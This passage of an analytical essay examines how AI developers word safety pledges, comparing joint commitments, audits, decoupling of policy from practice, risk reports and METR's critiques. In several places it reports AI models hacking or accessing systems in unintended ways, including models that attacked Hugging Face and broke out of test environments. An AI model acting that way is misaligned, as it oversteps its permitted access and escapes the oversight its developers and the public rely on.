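This also changes the incentive to be vague. Managers avoid exact forecasts partly because they may turn out wrong, but a developer can give an exact probability of catastrophe with little fear of being proved wrong. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is a range, like most earnings forecasts, but next quarter's results won't test it. A precise reassurance about catastrophic risk therefore deserves much less trust than a precise profit forecast, and the cheap-talk game is probably a better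 guide to such claims than the accounting studies.

Larkfield's promise about its 10-point limit is more like an earnings forecast, because the laboratory will produce a number and Larkfield will publish it. Findings by Skinner and by Choi and colleagues suggest that developers will make such promises more exact when they expect a good result, and findings by Cheng and colleagues suggest that they will also do so when they want readers to react strongly. A developer raising money might give the exact share of attacks its safeguards blocked, and mention a failed test only in general terms. There are counterexamples, such as Anthropic's detailed account of its models' unauthorized access in its filing for investors, though its lawyers had their own reasons to include it.

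The legal findings apply less well to AI developers. A company that misses an honest earnings forecast hasn't broken the law, whereas California can fine a developer for not following the framework it wrote. A company can also respond to legal pressure by no longer issuing forecasts, but the largest developers have to publish a framework, so if legal pressure makes them more cautious, they will probably change how they word it.

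Finally, a forecast is a prediction, while a safety promise is partly about what the company itself will do. But companies also have some control over whether they meet a forecast, and they sometimes adjust their accounts to avoid missing one. Auditors limit how far they can go. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure*, which covers companies around the world from 2004 to 2010, found that those with a stronger commitment to audits issued forecasts more often, and that investors reacted to them more. The relationship was weaker in countries that already protected investors well. Companies that are confident in their numbers may choose stricter audits, so this doesn't prove that audits cause forecasting. But it suggests that evaluators such as METR could encourage developers to make exact promises, as well as catch broken ones. A developer has more to gain from an exact promise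 if readers believe it because someone independent will check it.

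## Why joint industry pledges settle on weak wording

When several AI developers write a pledge together, any of them can refuse to sign over a single sentence. A company that would have promised something exact on its own may therefore sign something much looser.

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem in *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), a study of governments' attempts to limit fishing in the north-east Atlantic. If an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and each party judges it only on its merits, the agreement can go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. The least enthusiastic party gets its way because it loses the least if the talks fail.

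### Five firms and three texts

Suppose Larkfield and four other imaginary developers discuss how long to test new AI models before release. To reach an agreement, each would accept a minimum somewhat longer than its usual testing period: up to 2 weeks for Arden, 4 for Birch, 6 for Calder, 8 for Dunmore and 10 for Larkfield. The table shows how many weeks each would test under three possible versions of the pledge, assuming firms keep their word.

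| Text | Arden | Birch | Calder | Dunmore | Larkfield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| "At least two weeks" | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| "At least six weeks" | 1 (refuses) | 2 (refuses) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| "For an appropriate period" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

The two-week minimum is the only text that changes what the least careful firm does, and it adds just one week. The six-week minimum adds four weeks in total, even though Arden and Birch refuse to sign. But if Calder loses customers to Arden and withdraws, the total falls to 19 weeks, the same as under the weak text.

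The vague text doesn't change how any firm tests, because each considers its own testing appropriate. The firms may choose it anyway. Arden can carry on as before. Larkfield may prefer it to a two-week minimum, because regulators could mistake that minimum for good practice. Under the vague text, Larkfield can keep arguing that "appropriate" means seven weeks. The vague text also suits a government that wants all five chief executives to be photographed together.

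All five firms would keep the two-week pledge, but that doesn't show the pledge achieves much. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that countries keep most of their treaties even when nobody punishes breaches, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that countries may mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. The five firms' pledge has a total depth of only one week.

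### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of all eight commitments.

| What the companies promised | Could an informed outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack new models to find dangers | Only if a company skipped this, since nothing fixes how much is enough |
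| "Work toward" sharing information about risks, and set up or join a forum for safety standards | Yes for the forum, hardly for the sharing |
| Invest in protecting unreleased models from theft | Only in extreme cases, since the required security is whatever is "appropriately secure" |
| Reward people who report flaws | Yes |
| Develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images | Not easily, because there is no deadline |
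| Publish reports on significant new models | Yes, if there is no report |
| "Prioritize" research on risks to society | No |
| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | No |

The commitments do not name anyone to check whether companies keep them. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every leading model released since. If it means the day of release, a company could avoid them by releasing a model slightly weaker than its rival's best one.

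Some of the promises are also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. The companies agreed to protect their unreleased models as "core intellectual property", which they already had strong commercial reasons to do. They also agreed to build AI that could help detect cancer or fight climate change, which they would have wanted to sell anyway.

The best evidence of the least willing party's influence is that the companies didn't specify when they should release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that Meta had let people download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant. The companies agreed to release weights "only when intended", which rules out leaks but not any deliberate release. They also didn't explain how test results would affect a decision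 to release a model in any form.

But disagreement doesn't explain every gap. The companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images but not text, and Ee and O'Brien couldn't tell whether the obstacles were political or technical. Nobody had a reliable way to mark text in 2023, so the seven companies might have left it out even if they had all wanted to include it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

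The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, seem at first to contradict Underdal. The group was more than twice as large and included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, yet it promised more. Each company committed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model crossed one. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

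The companies could agree on such a strong promise because each sets its own thresholds. Arden and Larkfield could both sign this text, and Arden could then choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. They should take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also have to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all".

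Some of the wording was firm, however. The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Because of this deadline, Stelling and colleagues could name six companies that had broken the promise. The promise to consult governments as appropriate sets no clear test, so nobody can show that a company broke it.

The Seoul text also lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. When Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, it explained why at length, so it could argue that it had followed the text. A critic could reply that changing how a company keeps a promise is different from dropping the promise. The text doesn't clearly settle which is right.

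### The accord of 2026

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). On 29 September, their companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House with Google, Meta and Nvidia, but the steps they agreed to take do not include slowing down.

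President Trump also signed the document and posted it on his social network. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. The companies agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes each one.

The first layer is a set of "robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the most demanding of the four promises if "ensure" means that such incidents must never happen. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents. But a company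 whose model breaks into a system could say it had promised only to have controls. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must take a specific action, such as delaying a model's release.

In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator does a similar check. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

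The auditors have to determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If Larkfield installs a filter that it expects to stop one dangerous request in five, and the filter does so, Larkfield passes. An accounting audit is more useful because accountants share rules about what a company's books should look like. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so their auditors may eventually have something better to measure against.

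The companies also choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't settle how often auditors must report, what they may see or whether they can publish. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful ones from careless competitors. Arden has little reason to hire METR if it can hire an auditor who charges less and asks fewer questions.

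In some respects, the accord promises less than most of the same companies had promised in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and to stop if they couldn't stay below them. But it is firmer about outside evaluators, whom the Seoul text mentions only with the qualifier "as appropriate", and it adds the board committees. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had previously committed to them. Amodei, for instance, had already offered evaluators employee-like access. The accord may therefore have meant more change for companies that had done less to let evaluators in.

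It isn't clear which signatory was least willing. It may have been the government, since Trump promised on the same day not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". It may also have been Nvidia, which sells the chips and would presumably lose money in a slowdown. The chief executives who had called for a slowdown may themselves have been content to sign something that didn't require one. The text would probably look much the same in any of these cases.

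### What "morally binding" adds

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but no one announced how it would be enforced, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor the accord and said he would soon name someone to oversee it.

A moral obligation can matter even if no court will enforce it. Chief executives signed their own names beside the president's, and some may care about keeping their word, so a public signing could raise the penalty for an obvious breach. But it does little to make a breach easier to recognize, because people first have to agree on what "robust" controls are. Trump could punish a company more severely than almost anyone else, yet he praised the industry for "tremendous self-policing".

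Existing law may do more, since a state attorney general could sue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. But most of the accord's language is too vague for anyone to prove a claim false.

The people involved already describe the accord differently. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the work as finished. They would have had to settle that disagreement before signing a text with a schedule for stricter rules.

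### The European Union's alternative

A company has less power to weaken a pledge if refusing to sign doesn't let it carry on as before. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote a code of practice that explains how, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part before the final text appeared in July 2025. Signing and following the code makes it simpler for a developer to show that it is obeying the Act, but a developer that refuses must still show this some other way. The Commission can fine any of these developers that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

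Suppose a regulator would require Arden to test for about five weeks whether or not it signed anything. Arden would then have no reason to refuse a five-week minimum, and neither would Birch. If all five firms accepted it, they would test for 27 weeks in total, more than under any of the voluntary texts.

The Code is more exact than the three pledges in several places. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the regulator a first report within two days if their model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under the Seoul pledge, but under the Code a regulator can challenge those criteria.

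Meta still refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed, but no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

These refusals suggest that the drafters didn't give the least willing company everything it wanted. They could do without Meta's signature because the Act applies to Meta regardless. Even so, they had reasons to please the companies. They consulted the companies on several drafts, and a code that nobody signed would have been useless.

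### Do weak pledges lead to law?

A weak pledge may be worth having if it prepares the way for a law. Weak international agreements have sometimes led to stronger ones. In 1985, governments agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying it, and in 1990 to phase them out. But those governments had advantages that AI regulators lack. Scientists could measure the damage, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

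The best evidence from AI comes from California, which in 2025 required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do. In the law, SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily but that their reporting wasn't consistent enough. Legislators could copy the voluntary frameworks, and the companies would have found it hard to argue that publishing one was impossible. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules.

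The federal record is much less encouraging. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden followed with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to submit unreleased models for government review up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order is voluntary and forbids mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details of the review only with participating companies. Without those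 details, outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping their commitments.

The government's language about future law has also weakened. In 2023, the White House wrote that minimizing the risks of AI "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In the 2026 accord, Trump and the companies agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord followed a summer of hacking incidents, so the change probably reflects who was in office rather than how serious the risks seemed.

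A pledge can also make a law less likely. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett model firms that voluntarily do just enough that their critics no longer find it worthwhile to campaign for regulation. This isn't always bad, since campaigns are expensive and the critics get some of what they wanted. But the result is good for the public only if people can see how much the firms are doing. A vague pledge that changes nothing may still reassure people enough that they give up a campaign.

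Commentators are divided on the accord, partly over this question. Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Companies have continued to sign broad pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The ten principles call for "a human-centred approach" to AI. This wording is so broad that even a careless developer would probably claim to meet it already.

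A smaller group of developers might agree on more. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them. But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to that body. If AI developers could leave theirs whenever they liked, it could require only what its least willing member would accept.

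## When policy and practice come apart

A company that signs a pledge as broad as the Dumfries House Principles can carry on as before. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's goal. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that schools, hospitals and companies often adopt a policy because other people expect any respectable organisation to have one. If the policy gets in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep it for show and let its staff do what they find practical.

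Meyer and Rowan noticed that vague goals make decoupling easier. A hospital that promises to treat patients, but not to cure them, meets its goal whenever someone gets treatment. Organisations also avoid inspecting their own work too closely, and their members assume that colleagues are acting in good faith, so decoupling doesn't require anybody to lie. The engineers who test Larkfield's models may never have read its safety framework, and the people who wrote the framework may never have watched a test.

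In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation scholar Nils Brunsson described a less innocent process. Organisations often can't meet all the demands they face, so they may satisfy one group with what they say or decide and another with what they do. Brunsson argued that talk, which we usually expect to lead to action, can also make that action less likely, because people who have heard what they wanted to hear stop pressing for it to be done. If Larkfield's chief executive gives a moving speech about slowing down, safety advocates may relax, and the company may find it easier to speed up.

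### Ignoring a policy and following it pointlessly

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish organisations that don't follow their policies from those that follow them without achieving the intended results. They think the second problem is becoming more common. Auditors, regulators and campaigners increasingly check whether organisations do what they said, and it is much easier to check that someone carried out a procedure than that it worked.

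Larkfield could have either problem under either of its promises about biological risk.

| What Larkfield does | Under the precise promise | Under the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model that scored 14 points, unchanged | It plainly broke its 10-point limit | It can say that 14 points isn't "meaningful uplift" |
| Runs every test, but with a task that reveals little about real pathogens | Biologists can explain why the test is a poor guide | It can call whatever it did "rigorous" |

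Precise wording doesn't prevent pointless testing, and may even encourage it if Larkfield's staff start to care more about staying under 10 points than about pathogens. But it at least lets critics know which test they are criticizing.

### Plans that existed mainly on paper

In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. Many adopted plans that tied the chief executive's pay to results over several years, which shareholders wanted, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been doing badly.

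Westphal and Zajac found in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998) that share prices reacted well to announcements of new incentive plans, even at companies that didn't go on to use them. They also found that adopting such a plan could prevent more substantial reforms, which is close to what Brunsson would expect.

Their third study, *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), looked at companies that announced they would buy back their own shares. Companies were more likely to leave these programmes unused if their chief executive had power over the board, or if their leaders had seen this done before, at their own company or one they had ties to.

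Most companies that announced buybacks did carry them out. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach examined 450 programmes from the 1980s in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998). Within three years, the companies had bought an average of 74% to 82% of the shares they had announced, and more than half had bought all of them. About a tenth bought less than 5%, some perhaps for good reasons, such as a sudden need for cash.

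Researchers could establish all this because a company's accounts eventually show whether it bought the shares. They could not measure how far a developer has fulfilled a commitment such as "we will apply further safeguards as appropriate," because it doesn't specify which safeguards are required or when.

### Can talk pull practice after it?

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, defends companies whose talk about social responsibility goes beyond what they do. A company that announces an ideal gives its staff and critics something to hold it to, and may gradually come to live up to it. If people punished every gap between words and deeds, companies would talk only about what they had already achieved, and might aim lower.

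This is a theoretical argument, but András Tilcsik found something like it in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting system that it mostly ignored. To keep up appearances, it had to hire people who understood the system, and some of them believed in it. As they replaced the older managers, the agency began to follow its own rules. An AI company that hires safety researchers to make a promise look serious could change in the same way if the researchers stay long enough and gain enough power, though Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI before that could happen there.

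The chemical industry is a more discouraging example. Its Responsible Care programme committed members to improve their environmental record, but for many years it didn't require outside certification that they were doing so. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied more than 3,000 plants in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners hadn't joined.

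Researchers would have to follow AI developers' practice for several years to find out which account fits them. Suppose Larkfield promises ten weeks of testing and does six. If Christensen and colleagues are right, it should be doing eight or nine weeks a few years later, and improving faster than similar companies that promised less. If the promise is only for show, it will still be doing six. Larkfield could also close the gap by reducing its promise to six weeks, so it isn't enough to check whether its practice now matches its promise. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, nobody could measure the gap. Its staff would also find it harder to say that the company was falling short, and aspirational talk is supposed to work by letting them say so.

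Anthropic has closed gaps between its policy and its practice, sometimes by changing its practice and sometimes by changing the policy. It described its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, before it had them, and put them into effect in 2025, although it narrowed the standard that same month. It changed the policy instead for its pause commitment.

More recently, in September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about this kind of mismatch. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed hard to reconcile with its stated concerns, including deals for $500 billion in computing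 power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research.

Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better, such as a letter to Congress that played down its models' hacking. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic influences the industry much more if it stays at the frontier.

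That last argument can excuse almost any amount of acceleration, so it deserves some suspicion. But Amodei's words didn't make his critics relax, though Brunsson's theory suggests they might have. Calvin used Anthropic's stated concerns against it, and in November the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The delay fits the hopeful account better, but it is only one decision, and Anthropic may have made it for other reasons.

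### Scoring sixteen companies on their promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most systematic comparison of AI companies' promises with their practice. It scores all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments, which date from 2023, including the original seven and the nine that joined later. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report flaws. A company got one point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

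The published average score is 54%, or 53.3% in the detailed results. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic's publications described a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92.2%, but half of them made no models that generate them and got the points automatically. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium.

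The vague wording of the commitments made them hard to score. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6%. Random scoring with the same overall share of points would have produced agreement on about half. Wang and colleagues name this ambiguity as a main source of disagreement. For instance, they couldn't say how much a company must do to "protect children", so they gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. A company can therefore get credit for a step towards a goal while doing something else that undermines it.

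A company could get a low score without breaking its word. The signatories had promised to publish reports on their models, but not evidence about the other commitments, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against thieves in detail. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights mostly don't develop models. The researchers used only what companies wrote about themselves, so a company that described an excellent security programme and then neglected it would get full marks. The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed.

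### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's objections

Anthropic promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It followed that policy with its second report, published in August 2026, about six months after the first. METR reviewed the report and saw somewhat more than the public did. METR's reviews bear on Bromley and Powell's other question, which is whether following a policy achieves its goal.

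Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in one section that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers don't want. The argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of harm.

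In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

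If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it will rise as Anthropic improves them, and readers may not be able to tell from the report when that happens. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could therefore have been too confident.

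METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another part of the company's first report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

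The October review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without checking the company's systems. Their criticisms also don't show that Anthropic writes these reports for appearances. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters that help prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. A company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to publish either. The gap does show that a company's practice can unintentionally fall short of its policy for most of a year.

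### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by Business Standard. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Independent researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws exposing staff messages and users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

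The newspaper saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than memories of a conversation. The warnings also look prescient, since the models later broke out of their test environments. But executives at a large company probably receive many warnings, and reporters have less reason to write about the ones that came to nothing. The employees spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge how much of the company's security work they could see.

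OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary of The New York Times article. In November, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cited five people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI disputed that criticism too. The day before, it had announced that outside researchers would join its teams for a concentrated effort to improve security, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

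OpenAI tied for first place on protecting model weights in Wang and colleagues' scoring. That result is compatible with the employees' concerns, because they were worried about monitoring during tests and the scores stop at the end of 2024. But someone relying on OpenAI's publications would have had little reason to suspect that staff were worried about its security.

The executives may not have thought they were breaking a promise. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a manager with a launch date to meet can sincerely believe that the existing safeguards do that. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every test of a new model and to stop any test it couldn't monitor, the two employees could have quoted that promise in their emails.

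## Open-ended promises enforced by the relationship

Companies often leave their contracts with each other open-ended even when they could write exact terms. Many rely on what economists call a relational contract, an agreement that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship, whether or not a court would enforce it. If safety promises work the same way, their loose wording may matter less than it seems.

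### Why leave a contract open?

Contracts often leave obligations vague or unspecified, and Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that such gaps can be an essential part of a good contract. If a court can't verify some of what matters, it is often best to leave other things open too, including things the court could easily verify. Economists had usually explained the gaps by saying that exact terms cost too much to write, or that people can't think of everything.

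Suppose Larkfield hires a laboratory to test a model for biological risk, and may later want a larger follow-up study. Doing the first test carefully costs the laboratory an extra 3. Larkfield can see whether the laboratory was careful but couldn't prove it in court. Anyone can see whether Larkfield orders the follow-up, which would earn the laboratory 4. The follow-up is worth 5 to Larkfield if the first test was careful, but loses Larkfield 2 if it wasn't.

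| What the contract says about the follow-up | First test | Larkfield gets | Laboratory gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield must order it | Careless | −2 | 4 |
| Larkfield may not order it | Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Careful, so Larkfield orders it | 5 | 1 |

Under either exact contract, the laboratory gains nothing by being careful. The silent contract gives it a reason to be careful because Larkfield can withhold the follow-up after careless work. It also produces the largest combined payoff, so Larkfield could pay a higher fee at the start and leave both sides better off than under either exact contract.

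In this example, the party judging the work has discretion, whereas a safety framework usually gives it to the party doing the work, because the developer's care is hard to verify and it also decides what is "appropriate". Bernheim and Whinston's argument is therefore a better reason to give regulators some freedom in how they respond to careless testing than to give Larkfield freedom in how it tests.

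Discretion can also reward leniency. OpenAI and Transluce, for instance, haven't settled the details of the fuller assessment they intend to carry out in 2027. This gives Transluce a reason to produce the kind of report OpenAI wants, whether that is thorough and critical or gentle.

Vague terms may also be cheaper. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, point out that companies can pay for precision when they draft a contract or later, if they end up in court. Suppose an exact clause costs $500,000 in lawyers' time, while a loose one costs $50,000 to write and $3 million to fight over. The loose clause is cheaper on average if the chance of a dispute is below 15%. A judge also knows what happened, whereas the drafters had to guess. The companies can make a trial more useful by agreeing in advance who must prove what.

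A developer that publishes a vague promise also saves on drafting, but it will rarely have to pay for a trial, because most of its readers couldn't sue it for breach of contract. To copy the rest of the arrangement, the developer could accept the burden of proof, so that in any dispute over whether its safeguards were "appropriate", it would have to show that they were.

Companies use vague terms even when billions of dollars are at stake. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, study corporate acquisitions. The buyer can usually withdraw if the other company suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. Lawyers could define this as, say, a 20% fall in profits, but they seldom do. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of fighting over a vague clause can be useful because it stops buyers from using a small setback as an excuse to withdraw. If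 a trial costs the buyer $5 million and the buyer has an even chance of winning, it won't go to court to escape a loss of less than $10 million. A Delaware court first let a buyer withdraw on this ground in 2018, after the other company's earnings had collapsed.

However, the same expense would protect Larkfield from its critics. A buyer stuck with a bad acquisition could win millions of dollars in court. A safety group that thinks Larkfield broke a vague promise would pay just as much to argue its case, but would gain very little money even if it won.

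### When the relationship is worth more than the temptation

Without a court, a promise holds only if the relationship is valuable enough. Let V be what a relationship is worth to Larkfield each year, beyond what it would have without it. Let d be the weight Larkfield gives to next year compared with this one. If Larkfield breaks a promise, it gains T now, but its partner leaves for good. It then loses dV next year, d²V the year after and so on, which adds up to V × d/(1 − d). Larkfield therefore keeps its promise as long as

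T ≤ V × d/(1 − d)

With V = 10, the relationship can withstand temptations of up to 90 when d = 0.9, but only up to 15 when d = 0.6.

Even a fairly patient company can have a d of 0.6. If it gives next year a weight of 0.9 but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the relationship will end before then, d is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. AI developers may well think this way, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has less reason to protect relationships that depend on the economy staying as it is. The temptation to break a promise may also be greatest at that point, because a company that thinks it is about to take a decisive lead has a lot to gain from breaking just one.

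The formula also assumes that Larkfield's partner recognises a breach. If the chance of that is only 0.3, as in the earlier example of a vague promise, the limit of 90 falls to 27. Partners in a relational contract need to agree on what would count as letting each other down, even if their wording isn't something a judge could apply. Two companies that have worked together for years can learn this from experience and talking to each other, but most readers of a safety framework have only the text.

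### Rigid and flexible prices in the laboratory

Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested what happens when a contract leaves something open and no lasting relationship supports it. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), students traded as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds, with changing partners. A seller's cost was 20 in about four rounds out of five and 80 in the rest, and nobody knew the cost when they made the contract.

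The buyer could choose a rigid contract, which fixed the price, or a flexible one, which set a range and let the buyer pick a price from it later. Sellers competed for each contract in an auction. When the seller's cost was high, the rigid price was too low to cover it, so no trade took place. The flexible contract allowed trade in every round, so it should have been the better choice if everyone cared only about money.

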